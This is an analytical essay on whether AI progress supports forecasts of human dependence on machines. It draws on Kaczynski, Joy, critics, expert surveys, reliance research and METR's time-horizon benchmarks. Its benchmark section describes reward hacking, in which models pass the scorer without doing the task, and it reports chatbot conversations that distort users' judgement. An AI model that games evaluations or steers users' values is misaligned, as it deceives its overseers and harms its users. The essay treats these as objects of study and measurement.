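# Does the pace of AI progress justify claims that humans could become dependent on machines within decades?

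## The claim that people will come to depend on machines

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems for work that ordinarily takes human thought, such as translation, medical diagnosis or writing software. These systems have improved quickly, and some engineers, futurists and scholars predict that humanity will be unable to do without them within a few decades. This prediction is as much about people as machines, since a country could own excellent computers and still be free to switch them off, or be helpless without quite simple machinery, as a long power cut shows. Whether the pace of AI progress justifies the prediction therefore depends partly on the other assumptions behind it.

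### Joy, Kurzweil and the Kaczynski passage

The best-known statement of the claim comes from the manifesto of Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people over 17 years. It reached a wide public in April 2000, when *Wired* published an essay by Bill Joy, a co-founder and the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) recalls meeting the inventor Ray Kurzweil in the autumn of 1998 and getting part of Kurzweil's forthcoming book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. The book quoted the passage from the manifesto but named Kaczynski only on the next page. The passage troubled Joy more than the rest of what he read. Kaczynski had gravely injured a friend of Joy's, and Joy thought his actions murderous and criminally insane, but he still saw some merit in the passage's reasoning.

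Kaczynski supposes that computer scientists succeed in building machines that do everything better than people can. Machines would then do all the work, and people would either let them decide without oversight or keep control over them. In the first case, he argues, people might drift into such dependence that they would have "no practical choice" but to accept whatever the machines decide. He therefore rejects the objection that nobody would be foolish enough to hand over all power, because this could happen without people handing it over or machines seizing it.

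In his account, society and its problems grow more complex, machines grow more intelligent, and people gradually let machines make more of their decisions because machine-made decisions bring better results. Eventually the decisions needed to keep the system running become too complex for any human to make intelligently. The machines are then effectively in control, though nobody put them in control, and people cannot turn them off because doing so "would amount to suicide".

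In the second case humans keep control of the machines, but a tiny elite controls the large systems and the average person controls only a car or a personal computer. Since nobody needs ordinary people's labour any more, their fate depends on how the elite chooses to treat them. A ruthless elite might exterminate them, and a milder one might use propaganda to reduce their numbers. A kindly one would keep everyone fed, supervised and busy with hobbies, roughly like domestic animals. In this case too, most people come to depend on a system they don't control.

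The argument is strong because it does not require any machine to turn hostile or any decision along the way to be reckless. Its weak point is the opening supposition of machines that outdo people at everything. Kaczynski offers no evidence that such machines will come, and he gives no date.

The date came from Joy. He had expected Moore's law, the exponential improvement of computer chips, to hit physical limits around 2010, but recent work in molecular electronics persuaded him that it could continue for another 30 years. By 2030, he wrote, it would likely be possible to build machines in quantity that were a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000. That increase is about twenty doublings, or one every eighteen months for thirty years. He thought this would be enough for what Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec had in mind, and further on he wrote that this computing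 power seemed to make an intelligent robot possible by 2030.

Joy's date of 2030 therefore refers to hardware and what it might make possible. He gave no year for dependence, and he had doubts about whether fast chips would lead to thinking machines, because software was fragile, he had never felt that he was designing anything intelligent, and in his experience people overestimate their design abilities. His chief worry was engineered organisms, microscopic machines and robots that could copy themselves out of control, and he wanted researchers to give up the most dangerous lines of work.

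Joy also took his worries to Danny Hillis, co-founder of the supercomputer firm Thinking Machines. Responding to Kurzweil's vision of people merging with robots, Hillis said that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them. He seemed at peace with that. Kaczynski argued that people become dependent on machines through this kind of gradual adjustment.

### The reply that forecasts leave society out

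John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid, who had written a book on the social side of information technology, answered Joy the following year in *Don't Count Society Out* (2001). They grant that the dangers deserve attention, but they object to predicting society's future by extrapolating a technology's progress, as if courts, firms, regulators and protesters would not respond in the meantime. They call this tunnel vision. They argue that technology and society shape each other, and that anyone who watches only the technology will miss the social forces that slow it down.

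Their favourite example is R. M. Langer, a physicist at the California Institute of Technology, who predicted in 1940 that every household would soon get its heat and light from its own supply of uranium. He expected a reactor the size of a typewriter to power the family car, though families would mostly travel by nuclear rocket. As late as 1974, experts expected the United States to have some 4,000 nuclear power plants by the end of the century, but it had only about 100. Money, military interests, public protest, regulation and unforeseen technical problems had all intervened, and Langer's reasoning accounted for none of them.

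Two of their cases were more recent. The number of self-employed Americans outside farming fell from 1994 to 1999, the first five-year decline since 1960, although pundits had said the internet would free people to leave large organisations and work for themselves. The spread of genetically modified crops looked unstoppable in the late 1990s until lawsuits, regulators and wary consumers hindered it. One producer, Aventis, earned under $1 million by licensing a modified corn, then faced costs in the hundreds of millions after traces of it were found where they should not have been.

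These failures are hand-picked. Brown and Duguid note that explosive growth, such as that of the World Wide Web, is usually not predicted, so forecasters err in both directions. Only scoring old predictions, including the correct ones, could show which error is more common. Brown and Duguid's own view of AI has dated badly. They wrote in 2001 that computer science was almost as far as ever from a machine with the language or common sense of a five-year-old, but people now hold long conversations with software every day.

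A more serious difficulty is that most of the reply concerns Joy's main fear, extinction by self-copying technology, and only a little of it concerns dependence. On dependence, Brown and Duguid concede a good deal. In an endnote they call advanced economies "remarkably dependent" on fragile computer networks, then set the matter aside on the grounds that a threat to networks does not threaten humanity's existence. They also count the user's freedom to disconnect from the network or shut the machine down among the defences against computer viruses, but Kaczynski expected people to lose that freedom.

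Brown and Duguid's point about handover still holds. We can't tell from a curve of machine performance who will refuse the machine, delay it or write rules for it, and warnings can influence whether people do these things. Brown and Duguid observe that people like J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who led the building of the atomic bomb and then warned of its dangers, sometimes help to prevent what they predict.

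### The claim in 2026

People still make the claim in terms close to Kaczynski's. Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future research centre regularly asks experts what they expect from technology. *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age* (Anderson and Rainie, 2026) reports the latest round, for which the centre invited more than 4,000 people between 26 December 2025 and 12 February 2026. Of these, 386 answered at least one question and 251 gave a written answer to an open-ended one. Some 82% expected AI to play a significantly larger role in daily life and key social systems within ten years, and another 13% expected that change in 20 to 30 years. A majority (56%) thought that once AI had this larger role, it would influence, guide or control most or nearly all human activities and decisions.

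The written answers are more pointed. In the full report from the Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026), Kevin Taglang of the Benton Foundation expects people to grow ever more dependent on AI tools "without even realizing it". In the accompanying press release, *New Report* (Imagining the Digital Future Center, 2026), Salman Khatani, who manages a futures institute in Pakistan, estimates that perhaps five to ten years remain before AI's role becomes "too entrenched to reshape". A chapter of essays, *Overcoming Complacency and the Lure of Convenience* (Imagining the Digital Future Center), addresses the fear that people will happily give up control because life gets easier. One contributor, Rosalie Day, points out that smartphones have already made map-reading obsolete. Another, the futurist Jamais Cascio, suspects that people in the second half of this century will be highly dependent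 on machine minds and "better off for it".

Others in the canvass reject or distrust the forecast. In the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Closing Thoughts*, Michael Zimmer, who directs a data ethics centre at Marquette University, expects no dramatic expansion of AI's role over the next decade or two. He thinks costs, cautious institutions and public distrust will limit it to narrow uses, which is roughly Brown and Duguid's argument applied to current systems. In the full report, Seth Finkelstein, a programmer who calls himself very pro-AI, complains that people who predict AI doom shift the burden of proof by making a poor technical case and then asking others to prove that the disaster won't happen. It is fair to test predictions of dependence against the same complaint.

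A canvass of this kind collects opinions and doesn't measure what machines can do or how far people depend on them. Anderson and Rainie call theirs non-scientific and its sample nonrandom, and fewer than one in ten of the people they invited took part, so the percentages describe those 386 respondents and don't represent experts in general. The essay question also opened by telling respondents that AI was likely to play a much more significant role in their lives. Someone could be among the 56% without expecting any dependence, because "influence, guide or control" covers a film recommendation as well as an automatic refusal of a loan.

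### Four premises

The claim is easier to test as an argument with separate parts:

1. AI capability is growing fast.
2. The growth will reach human level or beyond within decades.
3. Institutions will hand over the work.
4. People will then be unable to take it back at a bearable cost.

Kaczynski assumed premises 1 and 2 and argued for 3 and 4. Joy's prediction for 2030 concerns premise 2. Brown and Duguid mostly dispute that 3 follows from 2, and the Elon essayists who fear complacency largely offer opinions about 3 and 4.

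If someone gives each of the four premises an 80% chance of being true, provided that the earlier ones hold, the chance that all four hold is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%. The chance that people will come to depend on machines could be higher, because they might do so even if some of the premises are false. Rich countries already depended on computer networks in 2001, though those networks had nothing like human intelligence, so a narrower sort of dependence could arise even if premise 2 failed.

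Supporting Premise 1 requires measurements made the same way over several years. The usual measure is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks used to score and compare AI systems. The systems of most interest are frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given date. Naomi Baron, a linguist who wrote for the Imagining the Digital Future Center, defines them by abilities such as planning, reasoning and directing agents. Defining them by rank is safer, since abilities that are rare one year may be common the next. An AI agent is a system that uses software tools to carry out a task of many steps with little or no human input. It can book the flights for a trip, for example, where a chatbot would only suggest an itinerary. High benchmark scores are evidence of skill at the benchmark's tasks, but showing that this skill carries over to ordinary paid work takes further evidence.

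Premise 2 is about the future, so the evidence for it is indirect. It consists of trends, reasons to expect them to continue, and the judgement of people who have thought about the matter. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that matches people across most cognitive work, and superintelligence means AI that greatly exceeds the best human experts in most intellectual fields. Forecasters define these terms differently, so two people who name different years for AGI may be forecasting different things. Baron, for example, requires AGI to be capable of the full range of human thinking, which is stricter than the definition used here.

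Careful forecasters give the probability that a definite event will happen by a definite date, such as 30% by 2035. A single outcome can't refute such a forecast, but over many forecasts one can check whether the events a person rated at 30% happened about three times in ten. Superforecasters are people with a proven record of accuracy in tournaments that score forecasts this way. Their record is mostly on questions that resolve soon enough to score, and it is unclear how well the skill transfers to events decades away.

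Reports of forecasts usually give a median, which can mean two things. For a group, it is the middle answer. If five people name 2030, 2035, 2045, 2070 and 2150, the median is 2045, while the average is 2066 because one late answer raises it. For a single forecaster, the median is the year by which that person thinks the event has a 50% chance of happening. The other 50% covers the event happening later or never.

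Assessing premise 3 requires evidence about how many firms, hospitals and ministries use AI, for which tasks, and how much staff check its work. Capability tests can't provide this evidence, because a hospital may own a system that reads scans better than its radiologists do and still forbid anyone to act on the results without a doctor's signature. The speed at which earlier technologies spread is also relevant, as are the laws, contracts and habits that slowed them.

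Evidence for premise 4 has to show what happens when the machine is gone: whether anyone still has the skill, whether there is another way to do the work, and how long recovery takes and how much it costs. Usage figures, however large, can't show this, because people use plenty of things they could give up within a week. Writers who warn of gradual disempowerment would add whether people still have enough influence over their institutions to make them give up the machine. Few organisations would deliberately remove a machine to find out, so most of the evidence comes from breakdowns and from experiments that take a tool away from people who have grown used to it.

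## What it means to depend on a machine

In everyday speech a walker who checks a weather app and a patient on dialysis both depend on a machine, but only the patient is in danger if the machine stops. Kaczynski predicted something like the patient's dependence.

### Use, reliance, dependence and surrender

Dependence is easy to confuse with use, reliance and surrender of decisions. A translator *uses* a translation program when she looks up a phrase in it and then decides for herself. She *relies* on it when she sends its version to a client without reading it, although she could have done the job alone. She *depends* on it when she could not meet her deadlines without it, or could do so only after a long and costly recovery. In *surrender of decisions*, people can no longer overrule the machine in practice. This would happen if her agency's software rejected every wording but its own and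 nobody at the agency could override it.

People can surrender decisions to a machine without depending on it. A bank's clerks might still be able to judge every loan application by hand, but the bank's rules might not let them overturn the software's refusals. Conversely, a hospital depends on electricity to run, but its staff still decide what to switch on.

Research in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment, mostly concerns reliance. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, treats trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. An operator may trust an automatic controller but not rely on it because there is no time to switch it on. The review distinguishes misuse, which is relying on automation inappropriately, from disuse, which is rejecting automation that could do the job. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* misused an automated navigation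 system by failing to step in when it malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In a case of disuse, some paper-mill operators rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

Researchers who study AI advice make a similar distinction. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) describes over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. People rely on a system appropriately if they can tell its good advice from its bad and follow only the good.

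Complacency and automation bias help to explain over-reliance on machines. Complacency means watching a machine less closely than it warrants. Parasuraman and Manzey, who reviewed the research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), found that it occurs when people have several tasks at once and their manual work competes with the automated task for attention. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of looking for evidence oneself. Someone with this bias may obey a false alarm, or miss a real problem because no alarm has sounded.

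An experiment with a chatbot shows the difference between over-reliance and dependence. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave reasoning puzzles to 1,372 people over three studies. Many could consult a chatbot that the researchers had secretly set up to be right on some puzzles and wrong on others. In the first study, accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than without a chatbot when the chatbot was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Paying people for correct answers and telling them how they had done did not remove this pattern.

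Shaw and Nave use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting a machine's answer with minimal scrutiny. Participants were free to ignore the chatbot, so this isn't surrender of decisions in the sense above. Nor is it dependence, because many participants who went wrong could probably have solved the puzzle alone. People without a chatbot did better than those misled by a faulty one.

*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) draws a related distinction between overreliance, a failure of judgement on a particular occasion, and overdependence, a lasting pattern in which people substitute the machine for their own judgement and learning. Either can occur without the other. A person might follow one bad answer and never do so again, or she might hand over all her work to a system that is almost always right.

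### A working definition

All these terms describe how people behave while the machine is running. To say whether they depend on it, one has to know what would happen if it stopped. The following is a working definition for that purpose and doesn't come from the human-factors literature. It needs four quantities:

- Y0 is people's output before they had the machine.
- Y1 is their output with it.
- Y2 is their output after they lose it.
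- N is the output they need.

People depend on a machine when they could not produce as much as they need without it. The amount their output would fall shows how much they would miss the machine, but not whether they depend on it. A photographer, for example, could lose half her output and still earn a living.

The shortfall has two parts:

N − Y2 = (N − Y0) + (Y0 − Y2)

The first bracket is the amount by which needs exceed what people could do before the machine, and the second is the amount by which their ability has fallen. If neither is positive, there is no shortfall, so every case of dependence involves needs that people could not have met before the machine, lost ability, or both. Those needs may be new, or they may be old, like those of patients with kidney failure before dialysis. Lost ability alone may not create dependence, because people often have more ability than they need.

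In a hypothetical insurance office that receives 90 claims a week, the assessors can settle 100 by hand. An AI system raises that to 160, so the manager doesn't replace everyone who retires, and new recruits never learn to judge a claim unaided. Five years later the system's supplier closes, and the remaining staff can settle only 60 claims a week, 30 fewer than the office receives. The office has lost the ability to settle 40 claims a week, but the shortfall is only 30 because it could originally settle 10 more than it needed to.

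Suppose a hospital's radiologists read 100 scans a week. An AI system raises this to 300, and the hospital opens a screening programme that requires 250. The radiologists stay in practice, so if the system fails they can still read 100 scans a week, but the hospital is 150 short. The whole shortfall comes from the hospital's increased needs, so no test of the radiologists' skill would have revealed it.

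The second measure is recovery time, which runs from the loss of the machine until people can again meet their needs, whether by relearning the work, finding a replacement or managing with less. Suppose the insurance office needs 20 weeks to train its staff, and output climbs steadily from 60 to 90 claims a week. The backlog at the end is half of 30 × 20, or 300 claims, which is unpleasant but bearable. The hospital could recover within a week by cancelling the screening programme. To keep the programme, it would have to find more radiologists, who take years to train.

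*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 specialists' views, includes one anonymous expert's opinion that overreliance reinforces itself and becomes extremely difficult to reverse once institutions have absorbed it. The insurance office shows how this could happen. Each retirement lengthens the recovery, which makes a manager less willing to attempt it.

N is the hardest of the four quantities to estimate. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, asked ten frequent users of large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to go without them for four working days. All ten were in South Korea, and six were students. One participant usually had ChatGPT correct her English emails to her professor, but during the study she decided the emails didn't have to be perfect, so part of her apparent need was habit. Another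 said she would not have joined the study if a coding assignment had been due, because she had never done one without ChatGPT and didn't think she could. She has no Y0 of her own, and the best substitute is what similar students could do before chatbots.

Competition can also raise N. A third participant in the same study had once seen using language models as cheating, but now thought that anyone who abstained lost out. If rivals all work faster with a machine, a worker may need it to keep her job even though her own skill hasn't changed. The study relied on self-reports from ten heavy users, so it can't show how common any of this is.

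### Power, food, maps and sums

The electricity grid is a clear case of dependence. When the power fails, a city's lifts, pumps and tills stop, and output falls far below what residents need. Most of the shortfall comes from raised needs, since people built tower blocks and cold stores expecting a steady supply. Some comes from lost ability, because few households still keep lamps or stoves that work without electricity. Recovery usually takes hours or days, but only because engineers restore the grid. A city that lost electricity permanently would need many years to recover. A recovery time therefore means little unless one also specifies whether the machine will be restored.

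People depend on factories that turn nitrogen from the air into synthetic fertilizer. Even if farmers knew every older method of feeding the soil, they might not grow enough food without these factories, because the population has grown along with the harvests. This dependence comes almost entirely from raised needs. If the factories stopped, the effects would come slowly, because stocks in barns and nutrients in the soil would last for a while. People couldn't shorten the recovery much by lowering their standards, because they would still need to eat.

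Satellite navigation is a less clear case, because some users depend on it more than others. A motorist who no longer learns routes has lost some ability, but could still get to most places with road signs and a paper map. An ambulance service that plans its fleet around live positions may have needs that no map-reader could meet. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) argues that someone who loses the older skill of navigating by the stars but gains satellite navigation is no less empowered, because she can still see her situation accurately and act on her values. She may nevertheless depend on the satellites, so dependence and disempowerment have to be judged separately.

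Many people do sums in their heads more slowly because of pocket calculators, but they hardly depend on any particular calculator. If one breaks, its owner can pick up another or work on paper. Ibrahim and colleagues set out the case for worrying less about this kind of loss, which is that the tool is highly reliable, the skill is narrow and errors usually do little harm. Losing every calculator and computer at once would be far more serious, because payrolls and engineering firms now need more arithmetic than clerks could do by hand. A claim about dependence therefore has to specify exactly what people lose.

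### Suppliers, technologies and judgement

Users who can swap one company's AI model for a rival's don't depend on that company. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a plan for insuring AI systems, most developers of AI applications keep a backup with another provider ready to take over. Their output may hardly fall if one company's model goes down. They may still depend on AI models in general, because losing all of them at once could leave them unable to work.

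A firm that depends on one AI supplier also depends on AI in general, since losing every supplier is unlikely to hurt it less than losing that one. But a firm that can switch suppliers may depend on AI without depending on any particular company. A government that makes firms keep backup suppliers may therefore end their dependence on any one company while they grow more dependent on AI in general.

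A firm can depend on machine judgement even when it has several models to choose from, if no employee can tell whether any of them is right. Having several models protects the firm from an outage, but from bad decisions only if the models make different mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that a small number of models now underpin applications in healthcare, finance and education, and that even separately developed models may share weaknesses.

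*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models make the same mistakes, using more than 350 models. In one dataset of multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choice. More accurate models agreed more often in their errors, even when different companies had built them. Some of this agreement may come from tempting wrong answers that would mislead people too. But Kim and colleagues also cite work on creative tasks which found that language models' responses resemble one another much more than people's do.

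They then simulated hiring. Each firm used a randomly chosen model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. Even with 20 firms, around 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had ranked people at random, the figure would have been 0.75 to the 20th power, or about 0.3%. Shared errors can't account for the whole gap, because firms that judged well would also agree about the weakest candidates. Still, an applicant wrongly rejected by a firm using one model can't count on getting an interview at a firm using another.

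Studies differ on whether switching suppliers reduces the errors that models share. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company had somewhat more errors in common. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), which examines AI agents in financial markets, found no such effect. In that study, two highly capable models from different companies made more similar errors than two weak models from the same company. Both studies suggest that models may become less able to catch one another's errors as they improve.

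### Whether the claim is trivial

Some critics find the prediction empty because people have long depended on machines. In *Bill Joy's Fears*, a reply to Joy's essay, Kilty (2000) wrote, "It's too late to worry about this." He noted that he needed a word processor even to complain about it. He argued that the Earth could not support anything like its present population without technology, and that people have depended on simple technology such as animals and crops for thousands of years without minding.

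Kilty is right about the facts under the definition above. People already depend on the grid and fertilizer in this sense, and AI caused neither dependence. If the claim were only that people will be unable to do without some machine, it would already be true, and the pace of AI progress would be irrelevant. The claim is worth arguing about only if it means that people will become far more dependent, or dependent in a new way.

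One reply is that depending on a machine for judgement is new. Older machines mostly supplied power or memory, and their owners still decided what to do with them. People who depend on a machine for judgement may lose the ability to notice its mistakes, or to decide that they should stop using it. In Pew Research Center's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Humans*, an earlier canvass of experts looking ahead to 2030, the neuroethicist Peter Reiner warned that lax oversight of industry could leave people "functionally rich and decisionally poor".

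Research on learning gives the reply some support. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) contrasts generative AI with calculators, spreadsheets and search engines, which took over narrow tasks but left the reasoning to the student. Generative AI can take over the reasoning too. Ibrahim and colleagues add that critical thinking and judgement are foundational skills, so a decline in them could weaken people's ability to evaluate information even on tasks they do without AI.

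But the line between judgement and the other things machines supply is not sharp. The navigation system on the *Royal Majesty* supplied a position, not a judgement, yet no one corrected its failure for a day. A weather forecast is a judgement, and anyone can compare it with the next day's weather. Whether people can detect errors without the machine's help matters more. They often can when a machine supplies power, because a dead lamp is obvious, but when it supplies judgement, their ability to do so varies a good deal.

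People have also always depended on human judgement they couldn't check, as patients do when they follow a doctor's advice. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that depending on machines is different because a few similar models make the same mistakes, while the mistakes of many human decision-makers are scattered. The error rates that Kim and colleagues measured fit that argument, but doctors who learned from the same textbooks can also make the same mistakes, so the difference is one of degree.

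Dependence is clearest for questions of value. No later event will reveal whether someone ought to have forgiven her brother, so if she leaves the question to a chatbot, she can't discover an error by waiting. Sharma and colleagues, some of whom work at the AI company Anthropic, searched 1.5 million conversations with its chatbot, Claude, for exchanges that could distort a person's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Fewer than one conversation in a thousand had severe potential to do so, though the rate was higher in personal matters such as relationships. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with at least moderate potential for distortion won more approval than average. People may therefore welcome handing over their judgement in this way, which would make complaints a poor warning sign. However, the study covers single conversations with one company's product,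 so it can't be used to judge how far institutions have given up their own judgement.

### Why human-level AI is neither necessary nor sufficient

Under this definition, people can depend on a machine that has no intelligence, such as the grid. They can come to depend on any machine if they stop maintaining other ways of doing its work or develop needs that only it can meet. Dependence therefore doesn't require human-level AI; people already depended on computer networks in 2001.

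Human-level AI is also not sufficient for dependence. People may decline to use a capable system, as the paper-mill operators did, or use it heavily and remain able to work without it. *Beyond Code* (2025) describes a study of programmers in Italy after the country banned ChatGPT. Over the short period studied, losing the chatbot had no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of their output, and less experienced programmers improved. ChatGPT was then only months old, so there had been little time for skills to fade or workloads to grow. The programmers might have fared worse after several years, but the effect would have depended on how long and in what way they had used the chatbot, as well as on the quality of the model.

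A better machine raises Y1, but the condition for dependence doesn't include Y1. Progress in AI affects that condition only indirectly, by giving people reasons to stop practising a skill or to take on work they could not do alone. Those reasons may be very strong, especially if machines become good at many kinds of work at once, because someone who loses one job to them then can't easily keep up her skills in another.

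## How the pace of AI progress is measured

Premise 1, that AI capability is growing fast, needs measurements that stay comparable over several years, which single benchmarks seldom provide. A score of 70% on a mathematics test can't be ranked against 40% on a programming test. Once models answer nearly every question on a test correctly, researchers call the test saturated because it can't measure further improvement.

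Two organisations have tried to get round this. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, rates a model by how long the tasks it can do would take a person. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, combines the results of many benchmarks into one score.

### Difficulty in human time

METR set out its method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). Skilled people are first timed on a large set of tasks. They work in programming, machine learning or cybersecurity, have about five years' experience on average, and generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. Where it has no reliable timings, it uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took while checking the task for faults.

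METR then gives the same tasks to AI agents built on different models. Each model attempted each task around eight times in the original study, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. METR now makes six attempts. A program marks the results, and METR fits a curve to them that relates the chance of success to the length of the task:

p(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−β(log2 h − log2 t)))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task and p(t) is the model's predicted chance of completing it. Fitting the curve gives h, the 50% time horizon, and β, which sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the two logarithms cancel and p(t) is one half. If h is one hour and β is 0.6, the model has about a 77% chance on a 15-minute task and a 23% chance on a four-hour one. METR's 80% time horizon is the task length at which the same curve passes through 80%.

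The time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an AI agent can complete, not how long the agent can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Doing many small jobs does not lengthen a model's horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could divide them up. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complicated program, where each repair exposes another fault.

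An AI agent with a 50% success rate may consistently succeed at some tasks and consistently fail at others. When METR gave OpenAI's GPT-5 tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, the agent succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running it again would therefore correct only some of the failures.

The results also depend on how METR counts cheating. Models sometimes find a way to satisfy the scoring program without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. METR looks for suspicious runs using language models, keyword searches and manual checks, and several people then decide how to score them. Suppose an agent passes four of six attempts at a task but cheats in two of those four. Its success rate is 67% if the cheating counts as success, 33% if it counts as failure, and 50% if METR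 excludes those two attempts. A few such decisions can greatly change a model's estimated time horizon when the estimate depends on a handful of long tasks.

### From a few minutes to a working week

In January 2026, METR introduced a larger set of 228 tasks, called Time Horizon 1.1, and recalculated the horizons of 14 models (METR, 2026). Later figures come from several publications. Lee (2026) reports METR's estimates for a series of models from GPT-3.5 onwards in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, discusses the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's measurements of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The last row of the table is based on *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal,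 2026), which relays an account of that update by the news site The Information.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | METR |
| o1 | December 2024 | about 40 minutes | Lee |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours (95% interval 5.3 to 66) | Cotra |
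| Claude Mythos Preview | tested March 2026 | at least 16 hours | METR |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a working week | Faisal |

The growth is enormous, but the later figures are much less certain than the earlier ones. The top of the interval for Opus 4.6 is more than twelve times the bottom. David Rein of METR warned readers, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Lee explains that METR needs some tasks a model can do and some it can't in order to bracket the model's ability, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks METR had.

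Long tasks are scarce because timing people on them is expensive. To time two people on each of fifty 40-hour tasks, METR would have to pay for 4,000 hours of skilled work. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. In a progress report the following month, METR (2026) already called the enlarged set nearly saturated. Since May, its chart has carried a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that set. The November update added much longer tasks, so the figure for GPT-6 Astra may be more reliable than the one for Mythos Preview, although the two aren't strictly comparable.

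In March 2026 METR (2026) also reported a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from following the data too closely. Correcting it cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of older models by less. The table's values for GPT-4, GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 predate this correction. Changing the tasks had a bigger effect in at least one case. The move to Time Horizon 1.1 raised GPT-5's horizon by more than half, from about 2 hours 17 minutes on the original set. METR notes that most of its new estimates fell within the old intervals, which were wide.

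None of this changes the conclusion that horizons have grown a great deal. A 20% correction is about a third of one doubling, and the horizon doubled between seven and eight times from GPT-4 to Opus 4.6. Even if Opus 4.6's true horizon was at the bottom of its interval, it was about 90 times GPT-4's.

### How long a doubling takes

METR plots the logarithm of each frontier model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line to estimate how long the horizon takes to double. The estimate depends heavily on the start date chosen for the line. In its January 2026 release, METR found a doubling time of about 196 days for models since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023, and 89 days for models since 2024.

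Other estimates fall between these. The UK AI Security Institute, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), put the doubling time of the 80% horizon at 4.2 months, and Anthropic, in *When AI builds itself* (2026), gave roughly four months. According to Faisal's article, the November update found a doubling about every 3.6 months. Press accounts can make the estimates look more consistent than they are. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) says the original chart showed a doubling every four months, but the original paper's main estimate was about seven months, with a possible speed-up since 2024.

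Over a year, the horizon grows about 17-fold if it doubles every 89 days, 8-fold if it doubles every four months, and less than 4-fold if it doubles every 196 days.

The following arithmetic shows what this means for a task that would take one person a month of work, or about 167 hours. Going from 16 hours to 167 takes log2(167/16), or about 3.4 doublings. Starting from the test of Mythos Preview in March 2026, that would take:

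- about 10 months at 89 days per doubling
- about 13.5 months at four months per doubling
- about 22 months at 196 days per doubling.

All three rates therefore lead to month-long tasks by early 2028, if growth continues and 16 hours was the right starting point. GPT-6 Astra provides one new data point to check them against. If its horizon of a working week means 40 hours, the horizon grew by 1.3 doublings in the roughly six months after the test of Mythos Preview, or one doubling every four and a half months. But METR gave 16 hours as a minimum for Mythos Preview, and if its real horizon was longer, growth since then has been slower.

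The straight line also depends on METR's assumption that each doubling of the time a task takes humans adds the same amount of difficulty, whether from one minute to two or from eight hours to sixteen. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and used data from 228 tasks and 26 models to estimate how human time translates into difficulty for AI. He found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes but elsewhere rises almost as METR assumes. A model can therefore go from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 far more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases.

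Frontier models crossed this easy stretch between GPT-4 in 2023 and o1 at the end of 2024, so some of the rapid growth in that period may come from how the scale measures progress. But the later climb from 40 minutes to a working week was at least as fast and took place on the harder part of the scale, so Fithian's result gives little reason to think the recent pace is an illusion.

### Success rates and unattended work

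People who want to leave a machine to work unsupervised care about how rarely it fails. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that 50% is a low bar and that METR has no data for success rates of 95% or 99%. Time horizons at 80% success are much shorter than at 50%. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model's original figures as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%.

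METR's formula can be extended to higher success rates with some further arithmetic. Rearranged, it becomes:

β = ln(p/(1 − p)) / log2(h/t)

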